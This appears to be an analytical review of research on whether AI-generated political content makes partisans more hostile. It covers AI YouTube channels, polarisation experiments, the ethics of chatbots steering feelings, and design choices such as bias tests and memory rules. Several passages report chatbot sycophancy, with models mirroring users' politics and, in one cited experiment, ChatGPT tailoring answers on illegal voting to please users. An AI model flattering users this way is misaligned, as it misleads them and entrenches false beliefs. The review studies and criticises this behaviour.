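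AI has made partisan content cheap to produce. One casting notice offered hosts $26 a video, and the founder wrote that he launched an average of two channels a day, relying heavily on AI. A newspaper with the same budget could not produce nearly as much. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* predicts that one of AI's main political effects will be to remove limits on production for groups with few resources.

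According to an internal dashboard that Tani found, the audience for one typical channel was 85% American, 80% male and 80% over 55, which doesn't fit the popular image of the heaviest chatbot users. If 85% of the whole network's views came from the United States, Americans accounted for about 38 million views, or one for every seven American adults. Those views probably came from far fewer people, who may have watched dozens of videos each.

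The videos are AI-generated, and YouTube's algorithm recommends them to selected viewers, but they are barely personalized because everyone who clicks sees the same script.

Ordinary users have similar incentives. In *AI Writing on Social Media Is Associated with Greater Engagement and Productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts for signs of AI writing. Posts with more of those signs got more reactions and comments than the same author's other posts, mostly because they were longer and had fewer links. Authors who increased their use of AI also posted 10.7% more often in the second half of the period than in the first. But LinkedIn is a poor guide to political feeds, since the heaviest AI users there wrote about politics the least (1.6% of posts, against 5.9% for the lightest users).

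### Campaign advertising

Campaigns spent at least $137 million on AI-generated advertisements during the 2026 midterms, according to a New York Times report cited by Kotran (2026) in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* A year earlier, Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) predicted that one side, probably the Republicans, would use AI much more than the other, citing the AI-generated memes that the Trump White House was already posting.

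The spending shows how much AI content voters could have seen but not how hostile it was. Kotran also quotes Harvard's Ash Center, which by late October had found no standout case of a deepfake significantly misleading a group of voters. Earlier evidence suggests that political advertising does little to increase hostility, since removing political ads from Facebook and Instagram for six weeks in 2020 had no detectable effect on polarization.

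### What hostile content earns

Hostile content attracts attention, but attention is worth much more to some businesses than to others. Yan and Miller measured both the attention and its value at the European newspaper, which earns money from advertising and from subscriptions of about $35 a month. They used an LLM to score articles for emotionally charged, us-versus-them language, and a second model to compare the articles' wording with that of politicians in parliament.

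People who choose to read angry articles differ from those who don't, so the researchers needed changes in exposure that readers had not chosen. They used two:

- **Editors' choices.** In some weeks the paper published more polarizing articles on a topic. Readers who regularly followed that topic saw more of them, whatever their own mood that week.
- **An election.** A national election raised interest in politics among readers at home, but much less among readers in a neighbouring country who share the language.

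When editors published more polarizing articles, readers spent more time on the site but were no more likely to subscribe. Us-versus-them content increased engagement by about 11.6%. Around the election, one extra click on such an article cut a reader's chance of subscribing that week by about 1.6 percentage points, and more subscribers cancelled. The researchers calculate that the subscription revenue lost was at least 59 times the advertising revenue gained.

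The estimated 1.6-point drop in the chance of subscribing is hard to take literally, because only 0.63% of readers subscribed in a typical week. The estimate may apply to readers who were already close to subscribing, or the statistical model may overestimate the drop. The direction is easier to believe, because hostile articles raised engagement without raising subscriptions throughout the study.

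This suggests that an AI company's source of income matters. A company that sells subscriptions to a broad public, or models to businesses, would lose customers if its chatbot became partisan. A company that runs ads on a free chatbot would earn more the longer people stayed, as the YouTube channels do. Vox notes that some AI labs plan to sell advertising, although their main business is still doing useful work for customers.

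Subscriptions do not guarantee political moderation. Gab sells a paid version of Arya to customers who know its slant. Yan and Miller's readers had chosen a newspaper known for balance, so their dislike of hostile articles may be weak evidence of how buyers of a conservative chatbot would react. However, Yan and Miller found that the effects did not differ with readers' political leaning, so even readers who probably agreed with an article's slant were no more willing to pay for it.

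### What "more than curated content did" means

If someone reads AI-generated partisan attacks instead of equally harsh posts by people, AI has not made him more hostile. The claim that personalized generated content deepens polarization more than feeds did therefore means that a person is more hostile than he would have been over the same months without the AI content, with everything else in politics unchanged.

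Comparing polarization before and after the launch of ChatGPT can't answer this, because wars, elections and presidents changed too. The comparison needs an estimate of what the AI content does and an estimate of what it pushed out:

net effect = (exposure × strength × persistence of the AI content) − (exposure × strength × persistence of what it replaces)

Each input can be measured in rough units. **Exposure** is the amount of hostile material a person sees in a week, with 1 equal to an ordinary week on the political X feeds that Piccardi and colleagues studied. **Strength** is the change in warmth toward the other party that one unit of exposure causes. In that experiment, cutting hostile posts by 91% raised warmth by 2.11 points, so one unit lowers warmth by about 2.3 points (2.11 ÷ 0.91).

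**Persistence** describes how far one week's effect adds to the next. If a share r of the effect survives each week, the total after many weeks is the weekly effect multiplied by:

persistence = 1 ÷ (1 − r)

Persistence is 1 if nothing survives, 2 if half survives, and 10 if 90% survives. Researchers have measured r, the share that survives, for gains in warmth, which mostly fade within weeks. They have not measured it for hostility that people keep reinforcing, so r is the least certain input.

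### Three users

The examples below assume that hostile AI content has as strong an effect as hostile human posts, that a moderate chatbot has no effect on warmth, and that persistence is 1. The exposure figures are invented to illustrate the calculation.

Anna stops reading her hostile X feed and asks a moderate, mainstream chatbot about the news instead. She gives up 1 unit of hostile posts and sees no hostile AI content, so the net effect is 0 − (1 × −2.3), which makes her 2.3 points warmer toward the other party.

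**Ben adds a partisan chatbot.** He keeps his feed and also asks a chatbot for attacks on the other party. The chatbot replaces none of the hostile material he already sees, so he takes in half a unit more each week. The net effect is 0.5 × −2.3, or about 1.2 points colder toward the other party.

**Carol watches hostile AI videos in her ordinary YouTube feed.** Her total time on YouTube stays the same, so half a unit of these videos replaces half a unit of others. If nine-tenths of the replaced videos were just as hostile, her hostile viewing rises by only 0.05 units, and she becomes 0.1 points colder. If only a tenth were, she becomes 1.0 points colder.

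| User | Hostile AI content | Hostile content it replaces | Change in warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, moderate chatbot instead of the feed | 0 | 1 | +2.3 |
| Ben, partisan chatbot on top of the feed | 0.5 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Carol, who already watched partisan attacks | 0.5 | 0.45 | −0.1 |
| Carol, who mostly watched other things | 0.5 | 0.05 | −1.0 |

Changing the strength makes these numbers larger or smaller but doesn't change their signs. The same X experiment also gives a much higher estimate. Adding 23% more hostile posts lowered warmth by 2.48 points, or about 10.8 points per unit. With that estimate, Ben becomes 5.4 points colder instead of 1.2. Likewise, if half of each week's effect persists, every figure in the table doubles.

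Whether AI content makes people warmer or colder toward the other side depends on what it replaces. If Ben replaced his whole feed with the partisan chatbot, he would take in half as much hostile material as before and end up 1.2 points warmer, even though everything he read would be an attack on the other side. If Anna used her moderate chatbot instead of a search engine and kept her feed, she would be no warmer.

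The two kinds of content may not be equally powerful, and then the rule is that AI makes a person more hostile if:

hostile AI content × k > hostile content it replaces

Here k is how many times stronger and longer-lasting a unit of AI content is than a unit of human content. In the British experiments, personalization made arguments about 5% more persuasive. If hostility worked the same way, k would be 1.05, and replacing one unit of human attacks with one unit of personalized AI attacks would lower warmth by about a tenth of a point. The partisan chatbot would leave Ben colder after he gave up his feed only if its attacks were more than twice as powerful as human ones. Nobody has measured k for hostility, so a large value is possible.

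### What AI content seems to replace

Kotran's hopeful case is about people like Anna, who turn to a chatbot "instead of scrolling a feed", but the usage data suggest there are few of them. In a Pew survey that Kotran also cites, 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information, more than for any other purpose. That use seems to replace Google more than X or Facebook. Only 1% of adults in Haner's survey named chatbots as their preferred way of getting news.

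Even a complete switch may have little effect on people whose feeds were not very political. Quitting Facebook for six weeks in 2020 barely affected how people felt about the other party. This fits the formula, since most Facebook users had little hostile material to give up.

Brookings cites research showing that people are less likely to click on links when a search produces an AI summary, so a neutral paragraph may replace a news article. For a reader who would have clicked on a partisan site, that is a small step toward Anna's result. But Vox warns that chatbots are also reducing news organizations' income, and if those organizations cut back on reporting, partisan channels might fill the gap.

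Carol's case matters most for older Americans, who made up most of the YouTube network's audience. It is hard to know what those viewers would otherwise have watched. YouTube recommended the videos to people likely to click on them, many of whom had probably watched similar attacks before, which would make the network's effect close to zero. But human commentators can make only so many videos a day. If a viewer used to run out of attacks on Democrats and switch to woodworking videos, an endless supply of attacks would add hostility.

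Current usage puts a rough limit on the effect chatbots could be having nationally. If the 3% of adults who often get news from chatbots were all like Ben, average warmth toward the other party would fall by about 0.03 points, equal to three weeks of the long-run American decline of 0.60 points a year. If the 15% who get news from chatbots at least sometimes were all like him, it would fall by 0.17 points, or about three and a half months of that decline. Most of these users are nothing like Ben, because they use mainstream chatbots that rarely attack anyone unprompted.

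These figures could grow quickly if more people used chatbots for news, if a large company began to fund its chatbot through engagement, or if hostility built up over months instead of fading. The missing input is what people stop reading when they start asking a chatbot about politics. Researchers could measure this without making anyone more hostile. A browser extension like the one Piccardi's team used could record what people read in the weeks before and after they start.

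## Is less affective polarization the right goal for an AI system?

When an experiment lowers hostility, researchers usually count it as a success. A developer who wants a chatbot to lower the hostility of millions of users needs a better reason than that. The argument for doing it has three steps:

1. Hostility between partisans harms democracy or social life.
2. Lowering the hostility reduces the harm.
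3. AI developers may legitimately try to lower it.

Experiments support the first two steps fairly well for everyday relations between partisans, but much less well for democracy, at least in the United States. The third step is mostly a matter of values, and it is harder to defend when people have good reason to be angry.

### The harm that goes with hostility

Partisans tend to treat people worse when they dislike them. For example, players in the nastiness game more often left opponents with nothing. *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity* (Voelkel, Stagnaro and Chu) cites other studies that link partisan animosity to workplace discrimination, avoidance of relatives and a weaker collective response to COVID-19.

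Few partisans support violence, however much they dislike each other. In a survey by Voelkel and colleagues, about 5,600 Americans who had received no treatment averaged 68.1 for animosity toward the other side and 10.8 for support for partisan violence, on scales from 0 to 100. In the two studies in *Moral Polarization and Out-Party Hostility in the US Political Context*, which involved 1,354 partisans, even the most morally polarized seemed reluctant to engage in a mild form of hostility toward opponents.

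Surveys can't show whether dislike causes any of these harms. A quick temper, for example, may lead someone both to loathe the other party and to approve of violence. In *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023) therefore changed people's hostility experimentally and checked what else changed.

In four of their five experiments, participants played a trust game. The first player receives money and can send some of it to the second player. The researchers triple whatever the first player sends, and the second player decides how much to return. Every participant was the second player and believed that the first supported the other party. In fact, the researchers had decided at random whether the first player would be generous or send nothing, and this stayed the same for three rounds.

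A generous opponent made people much warmer toward the other party and more comfortable with the idea of mixing with its supporters. It did not change their support for democratic norms, their estimates of unemployment and COVID-19 deaths under Trump, or their loyalty to their own party's members of Congress. The fifth experiment lowered hostility by other means, such as correcting false beliefs about the other party, and it did not change support for democratic norms either. Broockman and colleagues think the economy or a candidate's positions affect people's political choices more than their general feelings about the parties do.

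This is better evidence against the second step than against the first. The trust game mostly lowered hostility and did little to raise it, and the researchers measured the outcomes immediately. Decades of growing dislike could have weakened respect for democratic rules in ways that three rounds of a friendly game can't reverse.

Warmer feelings toward opponents seem to help democracy more in some other countries. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* describes an experiment in nine democracies. A third of the participants read that supporters of opposing parties have a lot in common, then listed at least three similarities. In the countries where the exercise worked, warmth toward opponents rose by 3 to 10 points. People there generally also became less willing to discriminate against opponents and more supportive of democratic principles, although Italians became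 warmer without these other changes.

The exercise had little effect in the United States. Lars Erik Berntzen, one of the researchers, suggests that American polarization may have become too high for an experiment to reduce, but Broockman's team and many others have reduced it. More likely, Americans' views on democratic rules have hardened and no longer change with their feelings about the parties.

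### Treatments that make people warmer and treatments that protect democracy

Voelkel and colleagues ran the largest test of the second step, published in *Science* in 2024. They collected 252 ideas from academics and practitioners in 17 countries and tested 25 of them on 32,059 American partisans. Each treatment was a short online exercise, such as watching a video or taking a quiz.

Of the 25 treatments, 23 lowered partisan animosity. The average effect was 5.0 points out of 100, and the largest was 10.5. Only six lowered support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election, and only five lowered support for partisan violence.

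With so many treatments, the researchers could check whether those that cut animosity most also improved other attitudes most. The table shows the correlations between the two effects, where 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Attitude | Correlation with the effect on animosity |
|---|---|
| Distrust of people in general | 0.73 |
| Social distance from the other side | 0.71 |
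| Opposition to bipartisan cooperation | 0.60 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates from one's own party | 0.56 |
| Biased judgment of politicized facts | 0.45 |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 0.25 |
| Support for partisan violence | −0.02 |

Before seeing the results, 98 academics and 51 practitioners predicted correlations of about 0.5 for both of the last two rows. They expected warmth to protect democracy much more than it did.

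Support for undemocratic candidates is the main exception. A voter may object to cheating and still vote for a candidate from her own party who cheats, because staying home would help the other side. Voelkel and colleagues suggest that this is why dislike of the other side affects people's votes more than their views on democratic rules.

The four treatments that cut animosity most, each by 9 points or more, also reduced support for undemocratic candidates. AI would struggle to sustain reductions in animosity that large. The less hostile X feed raised warmth by only about 2 points, and talking with a Republican chatbot raised it more, but most of that gain faded within a week.

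The two treatments that most reduced support for undemocratic candidates targeted beliefs about democracy directly. In one, people learned how few supporters of the other party back undemocratic actions, and in the other, they saw countries where democracy had collapsed.

Three treatments lowered animosity but raised support for undemocratic practices. One told people that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" that is tired of political conflict. It cut animosity by 10.2 points, the second-largest effect in the study, so a developer who looked only at feeling thermometers would have thought it one of the best treatments.

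The gains also faded. Two weeks later, the treatments that had initially worked kept about 32% of their effect on animosity and 7% of their effect on support for undemocratic practices.

Warmer feelings toward the other party do not seem to make people more careful about the truth either. People who dislike the other party more also share more false news, so a developer might hope reducing that dislike would reduce the sharing. Calianos, Seo and colleagues tested this with 785 American partisans who share political news online, in *Reducing Affective Polarization Does Not Affect False News Sharing or Truth Discernment* (2024; journal version 2026).

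Participants played two rounds of the trust game. Those whose opponent sent them $8 each time ended up with a partisan gap 4.7 points smaller than those whose opponent sent nothing. Everyone then rated, on a scale from 1 to 6, how likely they were to share true and false headlines.

The warmer group was no better at favouring true headlines over false ones. The difference between the groups was −0.009 points (95% confidence interval about −0.14 to 0.12), so any benefit was probably very small. Asking people to judge the accuracy of one headline beforehand improved their choices by 0.14 points, but that result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

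Jenke (2024), in *Affective Polarization and Misinformation Belief*, reached a different conclusion about what people believe, as opposed to what they share. Jenke found that polarization makes people more likely to believe false claims that suit their party. Calianos and colleagues reply that the causal estimate depends on a statistical model with strong assumptions, and that the trust game had no direct effect on belief in Jenke's data.

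### Should a company steer how citizens feel?

Even if lowering hostility reliably did good, it might not be a company's place to do it. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax bill has not agreed to let its maker change her feelings about the party that wrote the bill. The political theorist Christian Rostbøll argues in *Polarization and the Democratic System* that democracy depends partly on whether people form their opinions freely and rationally. A chatbot that secretly chooses its words to make a user like a party interferes with that process, even if she ends up happier.

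A defender could reply that every answer affects people's feelings somehow. Feeds that rank posts for engagement already do, although nobody set out to make users hostile. This is a good reply to anyone who wants AI to have no influence, but it doesn't justify a hidden aim. The objection would be much weaker if the company disclosed that its chatbot tries to calm political anger and let users turn this off.

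Some of that anger may also be justified. Rostbøll criticizes research based on social identity theory for treating dislike as an automatic result of belonging to a group, which leaves no room for people to have good reasons for it. Feelings such as indignation make sense only if a person thinks someone has violated a principle, such as honesty. If politicians are corrupt, citizens may be right to distrust them and feel angry.

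Some anger fails this test because the principle is bad or the violation didn't happen. Rostbøll also accepts that it would be better if nobody hated their opponents. He proposes mutual respect as the standard, which means treating opponents as legitimate rivals and equal citizens. People can meet this standard while disliking one another, so a feeling thermometer doesn't measure it.

Many partisans' feelings about the other party rest partly on mistakes, as when Democrats guessed that the typical Republican opposed environmentally friendly products. Other feelings rest on things that politicians really did. A feeling thermometer rating of 15 could reflect either, and nobody knows how much of Americans' hostility would remain if they knew all the facts.

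Reducing polarization can also favour groups that already hold power. Kreiss and McGregor (2023), in *A review and provocation*, argue that movements for equality often cause polarization because they threaten the status of dominant groups. Their main example is Black Lives Matter, the movement against police violence toward Black Americans. It used social media to win support among white Democrats and provoked a backlash among other white Americans. Kreiss and McGregor think platforms should be "solving for democracy, not polarization", and warn that reducing emotional content could hurt movements that rely on moral appeals.

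Much of the polarization they welcome is ideological, such as the growing gap between white Democrats' and white Republicans' views on race. A chatbot could make people less hostile to one another without changing those views. But a filter that removed angry moral language would probably catch protesters as well as people who enjoy insulting the other party.

It is less clear how a company could put their alternative into practice. It would have to decide which movements are struggles for equality, and the parties disagree about that. If it openly sided with one party's answer, many of the other party's supporters would probably stop trusting its chatbot, since even a warning about such bias made ChatGPT less persuasive in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment.

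### An accurate report that makes people angrier

These objections matter most when the truth is likely to increase hostility. Suppose a court finds that one party's leaders in a state ordered the destruction of thousands of valid voter registrations. A supporter of the other party asks a chatbot what happened, and an accurate answer makes her colder toward the leaders' party, including its ordinary voters. Her anger at the leaders is justified, but her new coldness toward the voters is not, because they did nothing wrong.

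The closest evidence comes from the megastudy's video about democratic collapse. It showed unrest and repression in countries such as Venezuela and Russia, and ended with footage of Trump supporters attacking the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The video lowered partisan animosity and reduced support for undemocratic practices by 4.7 points, but raised support for partisan violence by 2.3 points.

The increase in support for violence came from the most conservative Republicans. Voelkel and colleagues suggest that this group may have reacted to the Capitol footage, since many Republicans regard the attack as a legitimate protest. A developer who measured only hostility would have missed this increase and approved the video. Accurate reports of misconduct can evidently affect people on the side that committed it as well as their opponents.

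### Four possible goals

A developer could give the chatbot one of at least four goals. The table shows what each would mean for the woman who asks about the voter registrations.

| Goal | What the chatbot would do |
|---|---|
| Lower hostility | Give whichever answer leaves her warmest toward the other party |
| Avoid adding to hostility | Report the court's findings in plain language, without insults or speculation |
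| Accurate beliefs about the other side | Report the findings and explain who was and was not responsible |
| What she would endorse on reflection | Answer in a way she would still approve of if she knew how the chatbot had chosen its words |

**Lower hostility.** The answer that leaves her warmest toward the other party might be vague or even false. Developers would presumably rule out lying, but a chatbot can also mislead by selecting true facts. For example, it could open with an old scandal in her own party or dwell on the leaders' plans to appeal. A developer who ruled that out too would be choosing answers by their honesty, and would use lower hostility only to choose between equally honest ones.

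**Avoiding added hostility** requires a baseline. If the baseline is silence, the chatbot can't report the case, because any accurate report adds some hostility. If it is the partisan video she would otherwise have watched, even a slanted report would pass. The most sensible baseline is a plain, accurate account, because the chatbot would then have to avoid only the hostility that its wording adds. Wording matters. In Hruschka and Appel's study, a blunt chatbot left people colder toward those who disagreed with them than a considerate one did.

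**Accurate beliefs about the other side.** This goal applies to her beliefs about the party as well as the crime. The chatbot tells her whether polls show that most of the party's voters condemn or approve of what their leaders did, even though learning that most approve may make her more hostile. Accurate information often makes people less hostile because they tend to overestimate how extreme their opponents are. Conversations with AI can correct such beliefs. In the megastudy, correcting people's beliefs about how undemocratic their opponents were cut support for undemocratic practices by 5.8 points and support for violence by 1.6 points.

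Accurate information can have bad effects too. In one of the megastudy's treatments, people received accurate information that the average opponent would not accept disasters, such as many COVID-19 deaths, to win an election. The treatment lowered animosity but raised support for undemocratic practices. A series of accurate answers can also leave someone with a false belief. If the woman asks every day for scandals in the other party, she may come to think that her own party has none. A developer would therefore have to consider what users end up believing, as well as whether each sentence is true.

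**What she would endorse on reflection.** This goal best addresses the worry about companies steering people's feelings, because she would almost certainly object to a chatbot that secretly played down the case. It also lets her ask for a calmer or shorter version. But the developer has to guess what she would endorse, and some people might endorse hostility. When Milli and colleagues built a feed from the tweets people said they wanted, attacks on the other side remained about as common. People are also poor judges of slant and may see a chatbot that agrees with them as unbiased.

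If the chatbot makes the user more hostile, some of the harm falls on people from the other party, like the players who got nothing in the nastiness game. They never agreed to it, so the user's approval can't be the only test.

Accurate beliefs are the best main goal of the four, with plain wording as a limit on how the chatbot answers. This goal doesn't require the company to decide how warm citizens should feel toward a party. It should reduce hostility based on false beliefs while leaving room for justified anger. The main difficulty is deciding what is accurate when no court has ruled and the parties dispute the facts. Even then, the goal rules out giving people different answers to please them, as ChatGPT did on illegal voting in Bisbee and colleagues' experiment.

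## What can designers do, and what does each choice achieve?

A developer who wants a chatbot to give people accurate beliefs about their opponents in plain wording still has to decide how it should handle flattery, memory, one-sided requests and insults. Companies have tested some of these choices, but mostly by scoring the chatbots' answers. Independent researchers have tested others on people, but mostly measured trust or opinions. We usually have to infer from these other measures how a choice affects warmth toward the other party.

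### What an ordinary conversation achieves

The baseline is a chatbot with no instructions to persuade, flatter or calm its users. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared conversations with such chatbots to Deliberative Polls, a method developed at Stanford. In a Deliberative Poll, a representative sample of citizens answers a survey, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions competing experts and answers the survey again.

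In one study, 4,088 Americans each chatted for about ten minutes with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Three-quarters discussed proposals from four earlier Deliberative Polls on subjects such as taxes, climate and voting rules, and the rest talked about travel. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain support among people who discussed the proposals, but not among those who talked about travel. The six models had similar effects.

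After the chatbot conversations, the gap between the average Democrat's opinion and the average Republican's was 0.03 points wider on a scale from 0 to 10, which is indistinguishable from no change. In the Deliberative Polls, the gap shrank by 0.31 points.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may explain the difference, since a chatbot probably challenges people less than a room that includes opponents. They did not test this. Ten minutes with a chatbot also involves much less discussion than a Deliberative Poll. The study measured opinions, not warmth, so it can't show whether the conversations changed hostility. It suggests that ordinary helpfulness is not enough to narrow partisan divisions.

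### Training against sycophancy

Developers train models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. People tend to rate agreement highly, so this training can reward flattery. Developers can counter this by scoring answers for flattery and rewarding the model for avoiding it.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test for political bias with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, worded from charged liberal to charged conservative. A model grades the answers for five faults. The most relevant to hostility is "user escalation", which means mirroring and amplifying the user's political stance. The opposite fault is "user invalidation", such as putting the user's words in scare quotes. The other three are stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing political questions without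 good reason.

GPT-5 scored about 30% lower than OpenAI's earlier models on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, and it improved on all five faults. The earlier models were already near the bottom of the scale, with worst-case scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. The models showed little bias on neutral questions and moderate bias on emotionally charged ones, with the most bias on charged liberal questions.

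OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias, but most answers have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in 100 were political, up to 1% of political answers could show such signs.

The test grades text, and nobody has published a trial of how this kind of training affects users' feelings. The gain in warmth may be small, since in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, whether an own-party chatbot agreed with people made little difference to their feelings about the other party.

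The main risk is overcorrecting into bluntness, which made people colder in Hruschka and Appel's experiments. Companies also risk losing users who enjoy agreement. But in a survey of more than 2,000 people in 70 countries, described in Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree*, 77% wished AI did a better job of offering alternative viewpoints and corrections.

### Keeping memory out of political answers

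A developer can also try to give everyone the same political answer, whatever the chatbot remembers about them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for model behavior, ranks those rules by authority. A stored profile can override only the lowest-ranked rules, called guidelines. According to the blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version placed "assume an objective point of view" one level above guidelines, where only an explicit request can override it. On that reading, a stored note that someone is conservative should not tilt an answer about tariffs unless they ask for a conservative view.

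In the Princeton study of November 2026, ChatGPT's memory still tilted answers toward users, but so slightly that few users would notice if the tilt were removed. OpenAI acknowledges that its products do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

The simplest method is to switch memory off whenever software detects a political question, but this also removes useful facts. A soybean farmer who asks about tariffs probably wants to know about soybeans, and a voter in Ohio needs information about the Ohio candidates. A developer could keep facts about people's circumstances and drop only their views, although a person's job and state also hint at how they vote. Neither method changes how the model uses the current conversation, where Bisbee and colleagues found much larger shifts.

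### A general answer first

A chatbot can give everyone the same overview and then offer to narrow it, for example to the arguments for a policy, the arguments against it, or its effects in the user's state. This fits OpenAI's approach, since its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that users can override most defaults.

Nobody has tested this sequence directly. The best indirect evidence is that the unprompted chatbot in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues did not make opinions significantly more extreme.

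The drawback is an extra step for the user. People who always ask for their own side's arguments will still get one-sided content, though they will know they asked for it. That largely answers the objection to secret steering, but it doesn't make the content less hostile.

### Describing the other side as its members would

Many partisans hold false beliefs about their opponents, so a chatbot that describes those opponents accurately could reduce unfounded hostility. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) sets the goal that Claude, the company's chatbot, should be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing each side's views in a way that side would recognize and support.

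Anthropic's Paired Prompts method gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing perspectives, such as one for an essay defending Republican healthcare policy and one for an essay defending the Democratic alternative. A second model checks whether the two answers are equally deep, engaged and well supported. The test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics.

| Model | Even-handed answers |
|---|---|
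| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

Newer models have replaced most of these. The scores also don't show whether Republicans and Democrats would find a model's descriptions of their views accurate, because a model could caricature both parties equally. A better test would ask members of each party to rate descriptions of their own side's views. Some models would probably do poorly, since the simulated partisans in the study by Lira Luttges and colleagues were more extreme than real ones.

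Even a description of a group that its members endorse can mislead, because people like to see the best case for their views. If most supporters of a policy back it out of habit, the strongest argument for it is a poor guide to what they think. A developer who wants users to have accurate beliefs would need to add survey data on how many people hold each view and why.

### Rewriting hostile text

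Some AI tools could work on text that people have already written. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested whether a model could make liberal news more acceptable to conservatives. They took ten opinion headlines with short descriptions from the liberal channel MSNBC. Conservatives in an earlier test had trusted these ten less than ten others.

In the first experiment, OpenAI's o3-mini replaced emotive words in headlines with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism". The 176 conservatives who read the headlines did not find the new versions less biased, more trustworthy or more complete, and they were no more open to considering the writer's perspective.

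In the second, the model could reframe the whole headline. For example, it rewrote "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate" to describe the change as "viewed as permitting discrimination". Conservatives trusted the reframed headlines 0.37 points more on a seven-point scale and saw less bias in them. The 172 liberals did not object to the changes, and their trust rose by 0.16 points. Across both groups, people also became slightly more open to the writer's perspective.

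The gain came with some loss of fidelity. When other conservatives compared the original and reframed headlines, they saw a change in factual claims in 38% of judgments, versus 24% for the word swaps. The phrase "viewed as" turns the writer's claim into a report of what some people think, which is a real loss if the claim is true.

The researchers also used six models to simulate the participants, giving each simulated reader a real person's demographics and attitudes. In the first experiment, every model predicted improvements that real readers did not show. In the second, the bias fell by 0.96 points among the readers simulated by o3-mini, almost three times the 0.34-point drop among real conservatives. Three other models wrongly predicted that liberals would react badly. A developer who tested such a tool only on simulated readers would therefore have released the ineffective version and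 might have held back the one that worked.

Feroz and Kunst did not measure feelings toward Democrats. Trusting a headline more may make someone more willing to listen to the other side, but they could still dislike the people who wrote it.

### Requests that dehumanize opponents

Designers can make chatbots refuse to describe opponents as vermin or traitors, or have them write something less extreme instead. OpenAI prohibits its models from demeaning or dehumanizing people based on traits such as race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability. Its list of traits ends with "etc." but does not mention political party. A separate rule prohibits gratuitous abuse unless a user explicitly asks for it. An insulting portrait of Republican voters may therefore be allowed on request, as long as it doesn't promote violent extremism.

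Since early 2024, Anthropic has rewarded Claude in training for answers that fit certain character traits, one of which is avoiding rhetoric that could "sow division". Companies that build their own products on Claude can set different rules, within Anthropic's usage policy.

Nobody has tested how refusing or softening these requests affects the people who make them. Velez and Liu found that only insulting arguments hardened people's positions, so removing the insults may help even if the criticism stays.

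Refusing altogether is riskier, because people can get what they want from a partisan chatbot such as Gab's Arya, whose developers have no reason to soften its output. A rule against dehumanizing language must distinguish slurs from harsh but arguable charges, such as calling a politician authoritarian. If the chatbot lets one party's supporters make that charge more readily than the other's, it is biased, however the rule is worded.

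### Ranking by approval from both sides

When software can generate many posts and choose which to show, the choice matters as much as it does on X. Designers can rank posts by whether people on both sides would approve of them. Suppose 80% of Republicans and 10% of Democrats would approve of post A, and 50% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats would approve of post B. A feed that ranks by a Republican user's likely approval puts A first. Scoring each post by the lower of its two percentages gives A 10 and B 45, so B comes first.

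The best evidence is weak and comes from studies of human-made posts. Stray and colleagues tested one ranking that favors posts both sides like, and it had no statistically significant effect on its own. A generated feed, however, would not run out of such posts.

The feed would also need information on what both sides like, and asking real people about every post is impractical. A feed that relied on the simulated readers of Feroz and Kunst instead would overrate some posts and reject others that real people would accept.

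The other drawback is that an accurate report of one party's misconduct may please only the opposing party and so be ranked low. A developer could avoid this by using the ranking only for opinion pieces and ranking news by accuracy, but would need software that can tell news from opinion.

### Warning users about bias

A company can also warn users that a chatbot may be biased. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested warnings of varying strength in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, and the strongest made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive. In their preregistered experiment, each participant held an economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves, and ChatGPT tried to correct it in three rounds of conversation.

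Before the conversation, a quarter of participants saw no warning and a quarter read that AI models have biases that companies try to correct. The rest read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the other party. Half of this last group also saw information about the politics of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photo of him with Donald Trump or Nancy Pelosi, whichever politician they would like less.

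Without a warning, belief in the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with only 0.86 with the strongest partisan warning. The milder partisan warning had a similar effect, and both weakened the correction significantly more than the general warning did. The share of people who dropped the misconception completely was 34.4% without a warning and 22.1% with the strongest one. People who saw the strongest warning also wrote more, argued more, and were less willing to let an AI challenge their opinions again.

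The chatbot in this experiment was right, so the warning made its correction less effective. The same warning would be useful if a chatbot really were slanted against someone's party. But a chatbot that flatters its user poses a greater risk of increasing hostility, and a warning that it leans toward the other side would be false. A more accurate warning would be that it tends to agree with its user. People tend to miss this, but nobody has tested such a warning.

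### Why neutrality is hard to define

Several of these choices depend on knowing what a neutral answer looks like, and users, companies and researchers define neutrality differently. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study of users' views, in which researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth had more than 10,000 Americans rate the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions.

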